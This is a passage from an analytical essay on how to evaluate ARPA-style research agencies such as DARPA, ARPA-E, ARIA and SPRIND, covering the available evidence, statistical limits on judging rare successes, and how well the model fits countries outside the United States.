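Colatat (2015), in *An organizational perspective to funding science*, tested the claim that DARPA's managers bring together people who would not otherwise have worked together. He interviewed 39 DARPA-funded scientists and program managers, who described an intense style of management. He then used the reports that MIT researchers file when they think they have invented something patentable to match DARPA-funded collaborations with similar ones that had other funding. The DARPA-funded collaborations were at least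 6 percentage points more likely to be between people who had not worked together before.

Of these studies, Colatat's comes closest to testing something that program managers do, and it supports Erica Fuchs's view that managers build research communities. It may understate the managers' influence, because its method would have missed the silicon-germanium connection, from which Fuchs found no joint patents.

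However, DARPA's managers may prefer researchers who like working with new people, in which case some of the difference would have existed without the managers. The study covers only research at one university that led to a reported invention. New collaborations are also not valuable in themselves, since they can produce worse results than established ones. The National Academies committee suggested a similar study of ARPA-E.

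IRIS (2023), a research institute at the University of Michigan, announced a broader study of whether DARPA's way of funding research leads to more innovation. The team includes two of the researchers who reported in *Nature* that science had become less disruptive.

Before this work, the most extensive evaluation of DARPA was a three-volume history of some of its best-known projects, which Richard Van Atta wrote with two colleagues. Piore and colleagues point out that Van Atta's team chose projects largely because there was enough information about them. The team left out projects that DARPA considered but never started or started but abandoned, so readers can't use the history to work out how often DARPA succeeds.

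### More recent evidence

The National Academies' 2026 evaluation drew on many more years of ARPA-E's results. According to Grist, it found that projects with ARPA-E money were much more likely to obtain patents and further investment than projects the agency had turned down. This agrees with the study of startups but has the same weakness. ARPA-E's directors chose the projects they expected to do better, and those projects might have done better even without the agency's money.

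The evaluation also found that about 40% of ARPA-E's grants led to "crowding in", in which a startup shows that a technology is feasible and other companies try to replicate it. If so, comparing funded startups with other companies can underestimate ARPA-E's influence, because a funded startup might go bankrupt while competitors in the comparison group make money from what it demonstrated. But it is hard to know whether a competitor copied an ARPA-E project or was already working on the same idea.

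Economists also use "crowding in" to describe public research spending that leads companies to spend more of their own money on research. *The intellectual spoils of war* (2025) found that a 10% increase in government-funded research and development in an industry or company led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research there. Defense research raised productivity by increasing this private research. The study covers government research in general, so it suggests that DARPA's spending has civilian benefits, but not that DARPA's methods produce more of them than ordinary military research contracts do.

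Less is known about whether ARPA-E draws scientists into neglected fields, a main goal of its program directors. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that there is little causal evidence on how funding affects what researchers study, and that most of it comes from health research.

ARPA-H is too new for a similar evaluation. Even a three-year project that began in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the agency announced its first managers, would only now be ending. Any patents from it could take several more years.

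### The agencies' own figures

ARPA agencies and their supporters rely on a different kind of evidence. In 2016 ARPA-E announced that 45 of its projects had raised more than $1.25 billion from private investors and that 36 had led to new companies. AAU (2025), whose member universities receive some of ARPA-E's money, puts later private investment at nearly $15 billion, compared with $4.21 billion from the agency. Grist, citing the 2026 evaluation, reports more than $20 billion in "additional funding." IARPA's transition rate, which came from its director, is a similar claim.

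Private investors risk their own money, so these figures suggest that some of the technologies looked promising to people outside the agency. ITIF argued in 2017 that ARPA-E's funding turns companies into good candidates for private investment. This may well be true, but an investment that followed an award might have happened without it.

Many of ARPA-E's first startups already had investors, who might well have put in more money anyway. After 2010, 52% of its startups raised venture capital, compared with 40% of other cleantech startups. If ARPA-E's startups would have raised it at that same 40% rate without the agency, the award made the difference for only 12 in every 100. Even that may be an overestimate, since ARPA-E's startups had a stronger record to begin with.

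The same reasoning applies to the amount of money. If funded companies raise some multiple of what they would have raised anyway, the share that the award added is

additional share = 1 − (1 ÷ multiple)

The startup study's best estimate of the multiple was 1.9, which would make 47% of the money additional, or about $7 billion of AAU's $15 billion. The top of the study's range, a multiple of 5.1, would make about $12 billion additional, and the bottom would make none of it additional. These are not estimates of what ARPA-E added, because the 2010 startups may not resemble its other projects and the multiple itself may partly reflect good selection. They do show that the $15 billion figure is compatible with ARPA-E having added most of the money or none of it.

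Counting new companies has similar problems. In Goldstein's analysis for the National Academies, all 20 companies that formed after an ARPA-E award came from universities. A professor with a promising battery might have started a company anyway, perhaps a year or two later. The Academies' committee noted that most of the technologies in ARPA-E's projects originated before the agency funded them, although the committee thought the early money and advice had been crucial in some cases. A count of new companies also doesn't show how many are still in business.

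An agency's totals tend to grow as it ages, even if it isn't getting better. In the 2026 evaluation, ARPA-E had spent $4 billion and produced 1,400 patents, or about $2.9 million per patent, compared with $8.2 million in the 2017 assessment. The two evaluations may have counted patents differently, but much of the improvement probably comes from patents that came after the first count. Comparing the newer ARPA-E figure with EERE's $28.4 million per patent from 2017 would make ARPA-E look far better than it is.

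Follow-on investment can also understate what an agency has achieved. Large companies often use a project's results internally without raising money or starting a new company, and they may keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. In Goldstein's analysis, established companies produced fewer patents and publications than universities and startups, and attracted less follow-on funding. An agency that chose its partners by these measures would stop working with large manufacturers, even though they are often best able to put a new technology into production.

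### How far the evidence goes

Almost all the quantitative evidence about civilian ARPAs comes from ARPA-E, and Goldstein did much of the work. Besides the studies above, she co-wrote the research on how ARPA-E's directors departed from reviewers' scores. This is no reason to distrust her findings, and others can check the startup study because she and her co-authors published its code and anonymized data. But a peculiarity of ARPA-E, such as its early enthusiasm for batteries, could affect all these results. The evidence on DARPA is similarly limited, because Colatat worked on both MIT studies.

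The 2017 committee did not compare ARPA-E's value with that of other uses of federal money, and did not think the data then available made this feasible. It also thought it was too early to measure the agency's effects on the economy or the environment.

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E awards lead to more patents than other Energy Department awards | Supported | Technologies differ between offices |
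| ARPA-E startups patent more than similar companies | Supported | 25 startups, and ARPA-E chose them |
| DARPA funding goes with more new collaborations | Supported at MIT | One university, and only reported inventions |
| ARPA-E startups do better in business | Mixed | Better than rejected companies, but no clear difference from similar ones |
| DARPA awards lead to more patents than NSF awards | Mixed | More per award at MIT, but not per dollar |
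| Other companies take up what ARPA-E projects demonstrate | Some support | Hard to tell copying from parallel work |
| ARPA-E's awards caused the later private investment | Not established | Many companies would have raised money anyway |
| ARPA-E is a better use of money than other research programs | Not measured in 2017 | Too little data for a cost-benefit analysis |
| ARPA-E has reduced emissions or energy imports | Not measured in 2017 | Too few technologies had reached the market |

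## How can such an agency be judged before its projects pay off?

Congress sets ARPA-E's budget every year, so it can't wait for researchers to measure everything in that table. In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress asked for the evaluation that appeared this August. According to the National Academies, the law let the evaluators recommend closing the agency, though they were to judge its benefits only as far as the data allowed.

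The data on any ARPA are limited because a few projects produce most of the value, the value can take decades to appear, nobody can observe what would have happened without the agency, and some agencies keep their records closed.

### Rare successes

Private investment that followed ARPA-E's awards went to a small share of its projects. According to the Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the agency's budget, 258 of 1,700 projects attracted private equity, nearly $15 billion in all. The other 85% attracted none, so the average of about $9 million per project describes hardly any of them.

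Technologies that change an industry are much rarer than technologies that attract investors. Azoulay and colleagues point out that one industry-changing success can justify many failures. But they think it is impossible to measure how often such one-in-a-thousand ideas occur soon enough for the measurement to help politicians decide an agency's future.

Suppose one program in 100 is a great success at a good agency and one in 1,000 at a poor one. The chance that 60 programs produce no great success is about 55% (0.99⁶⁰) at the good agency and 94% (0.999⁶⁰) at the poor one.

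| Result of 60 programs | Good agency (1 in 100) | Poor agency (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No great success | 55% | 94% |
| At least one | 45% | 6% |

A good agency and a poor one will both probably have nothing to show. Someone who initially thought an agency equally likely to be good or poor should still give it a 37% chance of being good after 60 programs without a great success. ARPA-E starts about five programs a year, so it would take 12 years to learn even this much. A single great success, by contrast, would raise the chance that the agency is good from 50% to 89%. The calculation treats the programs as independent. If they all depend on the same market, they may fail together, and the lack of a great success would be even weaker evidence that the agency is poor.

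Comparing two ways of funding research is harder still. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new method raises the rate of great successes from 1% to 2%. By the usual standards, the test should detect a real difference 80% of the time and raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. The number of projects needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

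where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300, so ARPA-E's entire history of about 1,700 projects would not fill one of the two groups.

Evaluators need much smaller samples to detect changes in common outcomes than in rare ones. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of projects that lead to a patent takes fewer than 400 projects in each group. This is one reason evaluators study patents, even though producing more patents is rarely the reason for founding an ARPA.

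### Long delays

Azoulay and colleagues write that a three-year project to design a new storage device could be a tremendous success and still have no visible effect on the market or the environment for decades.

Interim results can be misleading. ARPA-E helped fund Natron Energy, which was developing sodium-ion batteries. Grist reports that in 2024 the company announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina, then failed to find investors after the presidential election dampened interest in electric vehicles, and shut down in 2025. An evaluator would have called Natron a success in 2024 and a failure a year later, though Grist reports nothing to suggest that the battery had got worse. Conversely, the Have Blue program for prototype stealth aircraft lost both of its aircraft during the demonstration, according to The Learning Agency, but the Air Force went on to adopt stealth.

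Progress reports can mislead too, because researchers tend to do the safe parts of a project first to get a good report and more money. Steven Chu, who set up ARPA-E as energy secretary, makes this point in Grove's *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (2026). He says a project may need four things to work, with only one or two of them in doubt.

A project might have four parts, all of which must work: three easy ones, each 95% likely to work, and a hard one that is 20% likely to work. Its chance of success is 17%. Finishing the three easy parts first meets 75% of the milestones but raises that chance only to 20%. Solving the hard part first meets 25% of the milestones and raises it to 86%. If the hard part fails, the agency can stop the project before paying for the rest. Chu says ARPA-E stopped projects this way without holding the failure against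 the researchers when they next applied.

### What would have happened anyway?

Many of ARPA-E's early grants went to improving solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, both of which later became far cheaper. Grist attributes the price drop to China's enormous investment in factories. An evaluator who asked only whether the technologies had become cheap would credit ARPA-E with progress made mostly elsewhere.

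The internet is a harder case to judge. ARPA paid for the ARPANET, and the agency's admirers often cite the internet as proof that its model works. Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, told Grove that this claim deserves some skepticism. The network relied on packet switching, which breaks messages into small blocks that travel separately. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had each developed it independently. Kealey asks whether DARPA made technology advance faster than it would have otherwise.

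Estimates of ARPA's contribution could vary a great deal depending on how long the network would have taken without it. If a network worth $10 billion a year would have arrived five years later, the agency contributed about $50 billion, however valuable the network became afterward. If somebody else would have built it a year later, the contribution was $10 billion. Kealey's history doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Two people had already invented the technique, but somebody still had to pay for a large network that used it.

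It is just as hard to tell how much the manager's judgment mattered. Azoulay and colleagues recount that Robert Taylor gave the ARPANET contract to a team that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, rather than to Raytheon, because he thought the team was a better "cultural fit." The team succeeded, but nobody knows whether Raytheon would have succeeded too.

Success stories also leave out failed projects, a problem known as survivorship bias. Suppose one agency has had ten famous successes from 1,000 projects and a rival has had four from 200. The first looks better if only successes are counted, but its success rate is 1% and the rival's is 2%. Kealey makes a similar point about DARPA, arguing that American defense research is so large that something was bound to come out of it.

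The same bias affects lessons about management. Visionary program managers made no difference if nine out of ten great successes had one and nine out of ten failures did too. But other agencies may decide to hire visionaries if they look only at the successes, and histories of the internet don't include the failures.

Christian Macedonia, a former DARPA program manager, believes that almost every DARPA program achieves something scientifically, but that a program has failed if the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health would have got the same results with the money. This is the right test for an expensive new agency, though applying it requires estimating what the other funder would have done.

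### Closed records

Outsiders could correct for the missing failures if they had a full list of an agency's projects and their outcomes. DARPA has rarely allowed this. Roland and Shiman, the only academics known to have used its archives, wrote a history of the Strategic Computing Initiative, which tried to develop machine intelligence from 1983 to 1993. Because their book covers only that effort, readers can't use it to calculate a success rate for the whole agency.

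DARPA's managers and directors evaluate their own programs, and Windham adds that they ask military leaders how useful the work is. This is a good way to manage research, but it means the people who chose the projects also judge them. The Commerce Department's former Advanced Technology Program, by contrast, had a highly respected evaluation unit.

Windham considers it an advantage that DARPA's managers don't spend much time reporting to auditors. An agency could keep most of that advantage by saving the proposals, decisions and quarterly reports it already produces, and letting outside researchers see them after a few years.

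### Comparing projects with and without funding

Evaluators with access to an agency's records often compare the applicants it funded with those it rejected. The 2026 evaluation of ARPA-E compared the two groups' patents and later investment.

Evaluators can compare changes in funded and rejected companies instead of their final results. Suppose funded companies averaged two patents before the award and six afterward, while rejected companies went from one to three. The final gap is three patents, but one of those was there at the start, so the award might explain the other two. This works only if both groups would otherwise have gained the same number of patents, which is doubtful when program directors pick the companies they expect to do best. Rejected companies may also find money elsewhere, in which case the comparison measures the effect of ARPA-E's support relative to other funding.

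Researchers can get a fairer comparison from a funder that strictly follows its reviewers' scores. If the cutoff is 4.0, a proposal that scores 4.0 gets funded and one that scores 3.9 doesn't, though the two are probably about equally good. If later results jump at the cutoff, the funding is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

When program managers can fund proposals at their own discretion, no cutoff score separates funded proposals from rejected ones. ARPA-E's program directors often pass over high-scoring proposals and fund lower-scoring ones, so the chance of funding rises gradually with the score. Researchers therefore can't estimate the effect of funding by looking for a jump in results at a cutoff. They also can't simply compare a funded and an unfunded proposal that both scored 3.9, because the director probably saw more promise in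 the funded one.

Managers could create a cutoff by ranking proposals before they know how many the budget will cover. If it covers ten, researchers can compare the proposals ranked eighth to tenth with those ranked eleventh to thirteenth. Managers would still choose projects by their own judgment. But a manager who wants a mix of rival approaches can't always rank them one by one. The comparison also covers only borderline projects, while an ARPA's success depends on its few best.

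Drawing lots is the most reliable way to make two groups alike. Suppose a program receives 60 proposals and can fund ten. The manager accepts the best six, rejects 42, and holds a lottery for the last four places among the other 12, which seem about equally good. The four winners and eight losers then differ only by chance.

An agency that held such lotteries in five programs a year would have 200 winners and 400 losers after a decade. If 40% of the losers produced a patent, the study could reliably detect an advantage of about 12 percentage points for the winners. The study still couldn't measure the rate of great successes. The agency would also have to explain to legislators why it had awarded millions of dollars by lottery.

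### Testing the agency's own rules

An agency can experiment on its methods as well as its grants. Azoulay and colleagues suggest varying the length of projects, the level of funding and the frequency of reviews, in addition to managers' terms. Review frequency is probably the easiest to vary, because an agency can assign projects to different schedules without hiring anyone.

Chu defends ARPA-E's quarterly reviews, arguing that if researchers have done nothing for three months, something is wrong. Grove asked him whether so much scrutiny defeats the purpose of protecting these agencies from bureaucracy. ARPA-E could test this by randomly assigning half of its new projects to reviews every three months and the other half to reviews every six. It has funded about 100 projects a year, so after four years it would have about 200 in each group.

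ARPA-E could compare how many projects reached their technical targets and how quickly it ended the hopeless ones. The results would help it improve its management, but they wouldn't show whether the country needs the agency.

### Recording predictions and failures

Adam Russell's proposal in Issues in Science and Technology separates technical failures from mistakes. A project can fail because the idea didn't work, which an ARPA should expect, or because people were careless. An agency with no technical failures may have made the mistake of taking too little risk. Russell wants agencies to record how risky each project looked and how many failed, and to analyze afterward what went right and wrong.

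Predictions can show whether an agency takes risks, and also how well its managers can tell which projects will succeed. Suppose two managers each run ten projects, and each has two successes. The first gave every project a 20% chance, while the second gave 60% to three projects, including the two that succeeded, and 5% to the rest. Both expected about two successes, but the second manager had a much better idea of which projects would succeed. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between each prediction and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. The first manager scores 0.16 and the second 0.07.

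An agency shouldn't reward managers for good prediction scores, though, because the easiest way to get them is to choose projects that are certain to succeed. Accurate predictions also don't make the projects worth doing.

Managers have to define success in advance, because people can find something useful in almost any failed project. The computer scientist Paul Cohen told The Learning Agency that "countless" DARPA projects in artificial intelligence didn't solve their problem but still advanced the field. He may be right, but an agency that can decide afterward what counts as success can excuse almost any failure.

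The main objection to publishing failures, as Russell accepts, is that it invites political attacks. But none of the proposals to close ARPA-E followed a finding that it had failed, so keeping quiet about failures would not have prevented them, though a public list of failures might have won those proposals more votes.

Publishing failures also helps other researchers. Steven Buchsbaum, who helped to launch HSARPA, says that funders have no incentive or forum to publish data that show conclusively why a project failed, so they unknowingly fund the same failed approaches again. An agency could reduce the political risk by announcing the failure rate it expects before it starts. The British government came close to this with ARIA. Frontier Economics' *R&D Moonshot?* quotes an official statement, made before the agency opened, that most of its programs might fail to achieve their aims.

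### Independent technical tests

An agency can find out whether a device works long before anyone knows whether it will sell. It can choose a measure at the start, have someone other than the inventors test the prototype, and compare the result with the best alternative available at the time. IARPA spends much of its budget on independent testing.

Comparing a project's result with the best existing technology matters as much as testing it against a target. Suppose a GRIDS team had produced a battery that cost $110 per kilowatt-hour, just short of its $100 target. That would be a large advance if the best commercial battery cost $300, but the industry would already have overtaken the project if the best one cost $90. Such tests suit batteries better than they suit research communities or new fields of science, and teams may design for the test instead of for the people who will use the product.

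### What the newer agencies measure

ARIA's formal standard can't be applied for years. In *Building for breakthroughs* (2025), ARIA promises to measure its success by the lives its work transforms, and says it works on "decadal timescales." Its founding chief executive, Ilan Gur, said that one breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT or the weight-loss drug Ozempic would justify the investment.

In the meantime, ARIA is tracking whether new technologies are emerging, whether it is bringing together people who might never have met, and whether investment is following. By May 2025 it had counted eight projects that led to British startups and seven that led to British subsidiaries of foreign firms. These figures show that ARIA is attracting businesses, but some might have started or come to Britain anyway. Kealey worries that ARIA's grants to companies could replace money they would otherwise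 have spent on research.

ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) describes a more systematic approach. During the year the agency introduced an annual evaluation of every program, to help it decide where to invest, and benchmarks for judging the progress and speed of individual projects. In reporting on its objectives for the year, ARIA said it had launched the first calls for proposals in eight new programs, one more than its target, and responded to 96% of quarterly reports within 30 working days. Only three of the eight programs met its standard for geographical diversity while it was developing them. These objectives are reasonable checks that a young agency is functioning, but they don't measure whether it chose its programs well.

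ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, says in the same report that one team went from concept to a field-ready battery prototype in three months, and that this could have taken up to four years under traditional funding. The four-year figure is ARIA's own estimate, since nobody ran the same project under traditional funding.

ARIA's founding law lets it avoid ministerial review for its first decade. George Freeman, a former science minister who backed the agency, told Grove that its leaders should still explain their strategy and performance to Parliament. A committee can be patient about results and still ask why ARIA chose a program.

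*Biomedical Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that ARPA-H had hired 66 scientific staff but had no process for planning its workforce. An earlier GAO review bears more directly on the agency's value. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H behind on efforts to prevent duplicative research, GAO says* reports that ARPA-H began awarding money before finishing a plan to avoid duplicating other health agencies' work. If the National Institutes of Health would have paid for the same research, ARPA-H fails Macedonia's test even when the research succeeds.

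### After three, ten and twenty years

Three years is long enough to see whether an agency has hired capable managers and given them control of the money. Its records should show what each manager expected, which projects the managers have ended, and whether other funders had turned the work down. Three years is far too soon to expect a great success, and one may never come. ARIA had 15 programs by March 2026, and if one in 100 such programs is a great success, there is an 86% chance that none of the 15 will be.

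After ten years, many projects will have finished. Independent tests should show whether their prototypes beat the alternatives, and the agency can compare its early predictions with what happened. Evaluators can also fairly ask whether anyone outside the agency is paying to continue the work, and whether funded projects have done better than similar ones that did not get funding. In 2017, about eight years after ARPA-E began operating, the National Academies found clear signs of progress toward its goals but did not expect it to have met them yet.

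After twenty years, people can reasonably expect a great success, but how strongly its absence counts against the agency depends on the success rate it promised. An agency that starts five programs a year will have started 100 by then. If it takes ten years to recognize a great success, only the first 50 are old enough to judge. An agency with a success rate of one in 100 has a 61% chance of having no great successes among those 50, compared with 8% for an agency with a rate of one in 20. An empty record would therefore be strong evidence against an agency that had promised one in 20, but weak evidence against one that had promised one in 100. Legislators should get the agency to state its expected rate when they create it, because twenty years later it could choose a rate that excuses its record.

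## Does the model fit research systems outside the United States?

DARPA does no research itself, so it depends on outside researchers. Bonvillian points out that the United States already had plenty of them, in universities, federal laboratories and, at one time, big corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs, so DARPA could "cherry pick" the most promising. The country also far outspent its competitors on research while the agency was young. According to Mansfield and Owen in *Visions of ARPA*, the United States spent $25.6 billion on research and development in 1969, more than twice the combined total of West Germany, France, Britain and Japan.

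One of DARPA's smaller programs shows how much the agency draws on the institutions around it. Gunnar Carlsson, a mathematician at Stanford, had National Science Foundation money to work on topology, the mathematics of shape. He thought topology could reveal patterns in very large sets of data. Benjamin Mann, a foundation official who had known him in graduate school, arranged for a DARPA program manager to hear him speak. The manager found Carlsson some exploratory money, then recruited Mann to DARPA with the prospect of a larger program, which Mann ran. Cheney and Van Atta report that Carlsson and his students or postdocs founded a company, Ayasdi, in 2008. It raised venture capital and grew to more than 100 people, and Mann later became one of its vice presidents.

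DARPA needed a good mathematician whom another agency had already supported, people who moved easily between universities, government and business, investors willing to back a new company, and rules that let a manager act quickly. The government's interest in analyzing data to prevent terrorism helped win approval for the program. The government is also the first buyer of other technologies.

Countries can meet these five conditions to different degrees. The table compares the United States with the two European countries that have set up civilian agencies partly modeled on DARPA.

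| Condition | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able performers | Many, but fewer independent research firms than before | Excellent universities, few independent research firms | Strong at incremental innovation, weaker at turning basic research into new products |
| Movement between universities and industry | Common | Limited, partly because companies have closed research centers | More than 40% of surveyed staff at the German agency came from business |
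| Public procurement | A large military buyer | Large budgets, cautious buyers | The agency can buy research, but later sales are uncertain |
| Capital for growth | Good for software and biotechnology, poor for products that need factories | Hard to find for expensive, risky scale-up | Harder to get than abroad, especially for startups based on new science |
| Freedom to contract and hire | Special rules for DARPA and ARPA-E | A separate agency with its own law | Restricted until a new law in 2023 |

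### The United Kingdom

In 2019 Britain's Conservative Party promised £800 million over five years for an agency modeled on ARPA. The next year Mansfield and Owen published their collection for Policy Exchange, a British think tank, to advise the government on how to build the agency. In the foreword, the American defense adviser William Schneider called attempts to copy DARPA in the United States and allied countries "unblemished by success." In the first essay, Bonvillian counted two successes, ARPA-E and IARPA, both American.

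The British contributors weren't worried about the quality of British science. David Willetts, a former science minister, noted that its citation score was 1.61, against a world average of 1, after allowing for differences between fields. He thought the weakness was in development. British governments have complained about this since penicillin, a British discovery commercialized largely by American companies. In 1975 scientists at a public laboratory in Cambridge invented monoclonal antibodies, which drug companies now use widely. The public body responsible for patenting such discoveries failed to patent them, and most of the rewards went to companies abroad.

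The physicist Richard Jones observed that Britain also has no direct counterpart to the private American laboratories that depend on research contracts, such as SRI International. The closest are design and consulting firms such as Cambridge Consultants. A British ARPA therefore has to rely more on universities, which have trouble with money that arrives quickly and can stop suddenly. Julia King, an engineer and member of the House of Lords, warned that universities would hesitate to recruit researchers whose contracts they might soon have to end. A contract research firm can more easily move its staff to another client's project. King wanted universities to have enough core funding to do the same.

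King also thought the supply of program managers could be the main limit on the agency's size. Over the previous 25 years, British companies had closed many of their research centers, so fewer people in industry followed academic science. People who could see where a discovery might be useful didn't fit easily into a career in either industry or academia. ARIA, the agency Britain eventually created, has also found the right people scarce. But so have former leaders of DARPA, so Britain may not be as far behind as she feared.

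#### A large budget without a willing buyer

Nancy Rothwell and Luke Georghiou, of the University of Manchester, wrote that Britain lacks the large and technologically adventurous defense sector that helps DARPA. Tim Bradshaw, who represented Britain's leading research universities, wrote that the Ministry of Defence spent £22 billion on procurement in 2017–18, compared with $147 billion at the Pentagon. At about $1.30 to the pound, Britain spent roughly a fifth as much.

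But the British public sector spent £284 billion on procurement that year, about two and a half times the Pentagon's figure. Bradshaw suggested reserving 5% of it for innovative products, or about £14 billion a year. The comparison with the Pentagon overstates Britain's advantage, because hospitals and local councils buy many things that no ARPA would invent. Still, £14 billion is more than 50 times the agency's planned annual budget, so the government could be an important early customer if it wanted to.

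Britain already had a scheme that paid companies to develop products the public sector might need. Rothwell and Georghiou reported that public bodies generally didn't buy the products, because the officials who controlled the budgets didn't want to take risks. Government reviews had recognized the problem in 2003, 2004 and 2005, and Bradshaw had written a report on it in 2006. A new research agency doesn't give a hospital manager any more reason to buy an unproven device.

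#### Inside or outside the existing funder?

The contributors disagreed most openly about whether to put the new agency inside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Jo Johnson, another former science minister, wanted it inside. He argued that UKRI could already award grants, so the agency could start quickly and share UKRI's administration, while a separate body might duplicate UKRI's work and weaken its oversight of the whole system. Jones also favored starting the agency there, and considered this a good test of whether UKRI could tolerate risk. Bradshaw wanted two very separate organizations. Willetts, on balance, wanted the two to keep distinct identities and work closely together.

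Johnson's case is strong on speed and cost, but an agency inside UKRI would probably have inherited some of UKRI's constraints. Willetts complained that UKRI's supervisors were intrusive and gave it money in many separate "jam-jars." King recalled that the bill creating UKRI had originally stopped it from making investments without the Treasury's permission. But HSARPA's history suggests that control over money matters more than where an agency sits in government. An agency inside UKRI with a protected budget and its own rules could have been freer than a separate one that needed a ministry's approval for everything. Parliament chose a separate agency, although Germany had found that separation alone wasn't enough to give an agency that freedom.

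### Germany

Germany founded SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, in Leipzig in 2019 as a company owned by the federal government. According to SPRIND's supervisory board, the country's research system had focused mainly on incremental innovation and had often failed to put excellent basic research to use.

Berghäuser, Stolz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation der SPRIND GmbH*, an assessment for the research ministry, found that the law hampered SPRIND by leaving it only one way to give an idea large, long-term support after testing it. SPRIND had to set up a subsidiary wholly owned by the federal government, finance it with loans, and have it sign a cooperation contract with the inventor's company. By September 2024 there were 14 such subsidiaries. The evaluators judged the arrangement "rather unsuitable" because it produced research companies with no commercial activity instead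 of agile startups. These companies had trouble developing technology around what customers wanted, and the negotiations over who owned the inventions were complex.

At the end of 2023 the German parliament passed a law that gave SPRIND more freedom, including the right to buy stakes in existing companies. The evaluators thought buying stakes was better than using subsidiaries, though they would keep subsidiaries for some projects, such as complex technical infrastructure. The law also kept limited supervision by the research ministry, which several experts had considered unnecessary.

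A second evaluation, in November 2025, examined that supervision. Members of parliament from the AfD party say it concluded that the supervision had no recognizable benefit and that SPRIND could do without it. In its reply to their questions, *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government says that the ministry and SPRIND are drafting principles for working together. The government also says it has never used its power as sole owner to intervene with the supervisory board.

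Germany therefore removed a serious legal obstacle within about four years. A shortage of capital is harder to fix by passing a law. Berghäuser and colleagues report that German startups, especially those based on new science and engineering, still have more trouble getting risk capital than their foreign competitors. SPRIND surveyed 235 project teams in December 2025, and 81 of the 162 that replied had made some sales. Their total revenue for the year was about €71 million, an average of less than €0.9 million for each team with sales. Low revenue is not surprising because most of the projects are at an early stage, but the teams will need outside money to build factories.

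SPRIND doesn't seem to lack applicants. In the first quarter of 2026 it received 297 proposals, almost three times its target, and found breakthrough potential in 14% of proposals, against a target of 3%. Either Germany has more radical ideas than its government expected, or SPRIND judges them generously. By the end of April 2026 it had funded 314 projects and had declined to continue 172 after concluding that they couldn't achieve their disruptive potential.

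SPRIND has changed the ARPA model a good deal. It has no fixed themes and takes ideas from anyone, while an ARPA program manager usually chooses a target and looks for teams to reach it. The evaluators think this openness suits Germany, whose strengths are spread across many industries, but they warn that it encourages politicians to press for their own favorites. SPRIND comes closest to ARPA in its competitions, where it sets the goal, pays several teams and drops some at each stage. It had held nine competitions, with 77 teams, by September 2024. Even if SPRIND is a great success, the parts of the model it shares with DARPA may have contributed little.

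### Japan

Japan's Cabinet Office sponsored ImPACT, a high-risk research program partly inspired by DARPA. Cheney and Van Atta wrote their study of DARPA for NEDO, a Japanese public agency for energy and industrial technology, and finished by asking which version of DARPA a newcomer should copy. One possibility is the agency of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which supported semiconductors and other industries through consortia of companies. Another is the Defense Sciences Office, where managers look for breakthroughs in basic science, as in Carlsson's program. A third, for an agency with a well-defined need to meet, is the offices that build military systems.

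Bonvillian classes Japan, like Germany, as a country where manufacturers lead innovation. Companies there use their manufacturing experience to develop new products and processes, with strong government support. The consortium version of DARPA, which the United States adopted partly to compete with Japan, fits this system well, but it would mostly reinforce what Japanese industry already does. For research that companies wouldn't otherwise do, the Defense Sciences Office is a better guide. Its programs depend on people like Mann, who can move from a university to a government agency and on to a startup, and having excellent manufacturers doesn't guarantee a supply of such people.

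Cheney and Van Atta note that the researchers, contractors and think tanks that supply DARPA with ideas grew up alongside it and were less developed when the agency was young. They suggest that early DARPA may be a more useful guide for a new agency than the present one. Bonvillian agrees that DARPA trained experts where it couldn't find enough. A new ARPA in a country without an American-style research system can therefore develop some of the researchers and contractors it needs. But early DARPA had MIT and Stanford to draw on from the start, and the country would have to accept spending the agency's first years training people.

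### Does the model still fit the United States?

Benjamin Reinhardt of Speculative Technologies told Science|Business that even in the United States, DARPA's way of working is less effective now than it was in the last century. DARPA used to place contracts with independent laboratories and small research companies, many of which have since merged or disappeared. Those left to do the work are mostly universities, which want to publish papers, and startups, which are under "extreme pressure" to make money. A startup with investors waiting for its first product has little reason to spend two years on what Reinhardt calls a research "side quest," even if DARPA pays for it.

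This could easily make a program worse without anyone noticing. The manager still gets proposals, but the universities propose work they can publish and the startups propose work they were going to do anyway. Reinhardt's answer is to raise money for his own laboratory, which goes against DARPA's practice of leaving all research to others.

He gives no figures for the decline, and independent performers still exist. In its artificial arm program, which began in 2006, DARPA gave one project to the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which coordinated more than 30 institutions and companies, and another to DEKA, the inventor Dean Kamen's research firm. IARPA's director told Bonvillian in 2017 that about a third of the agency's funding went to small firms, the same share as went to universities. But some of these firms may be ordinary startups, and the figure doesn't show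 how many would take on work unrelated to their own products.

Bonvillian reports that the United States also lost a third of its manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010, and that its venture capitalists have largely stopped backing products that need factories. He thinks both changes make it harder for DARPA and its clones to get new technologies into use. An American battery startup may now be as short of money as a German one, and it has fewer manufacturers nearby that could help it build a production line.

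Bonvillian's explanation of DARPA's success applies best to the United States of a few decades ago. The country still has the largest military buyer and many of the best universities. But when a European ARPA can't find a research firm to take on a strange project, the cause may be a change in how research is organized that has affected America too.

### How many programs can a small country afford?

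Willetts calculated that a British DARPA should have about a tenth of DARPA's budget, or £250 million a year, because Britain's economy was about a fifth the size of America's and its public spending on research and development was about half as large a share of GDP. Jones used a different method and arrived at £200 million.

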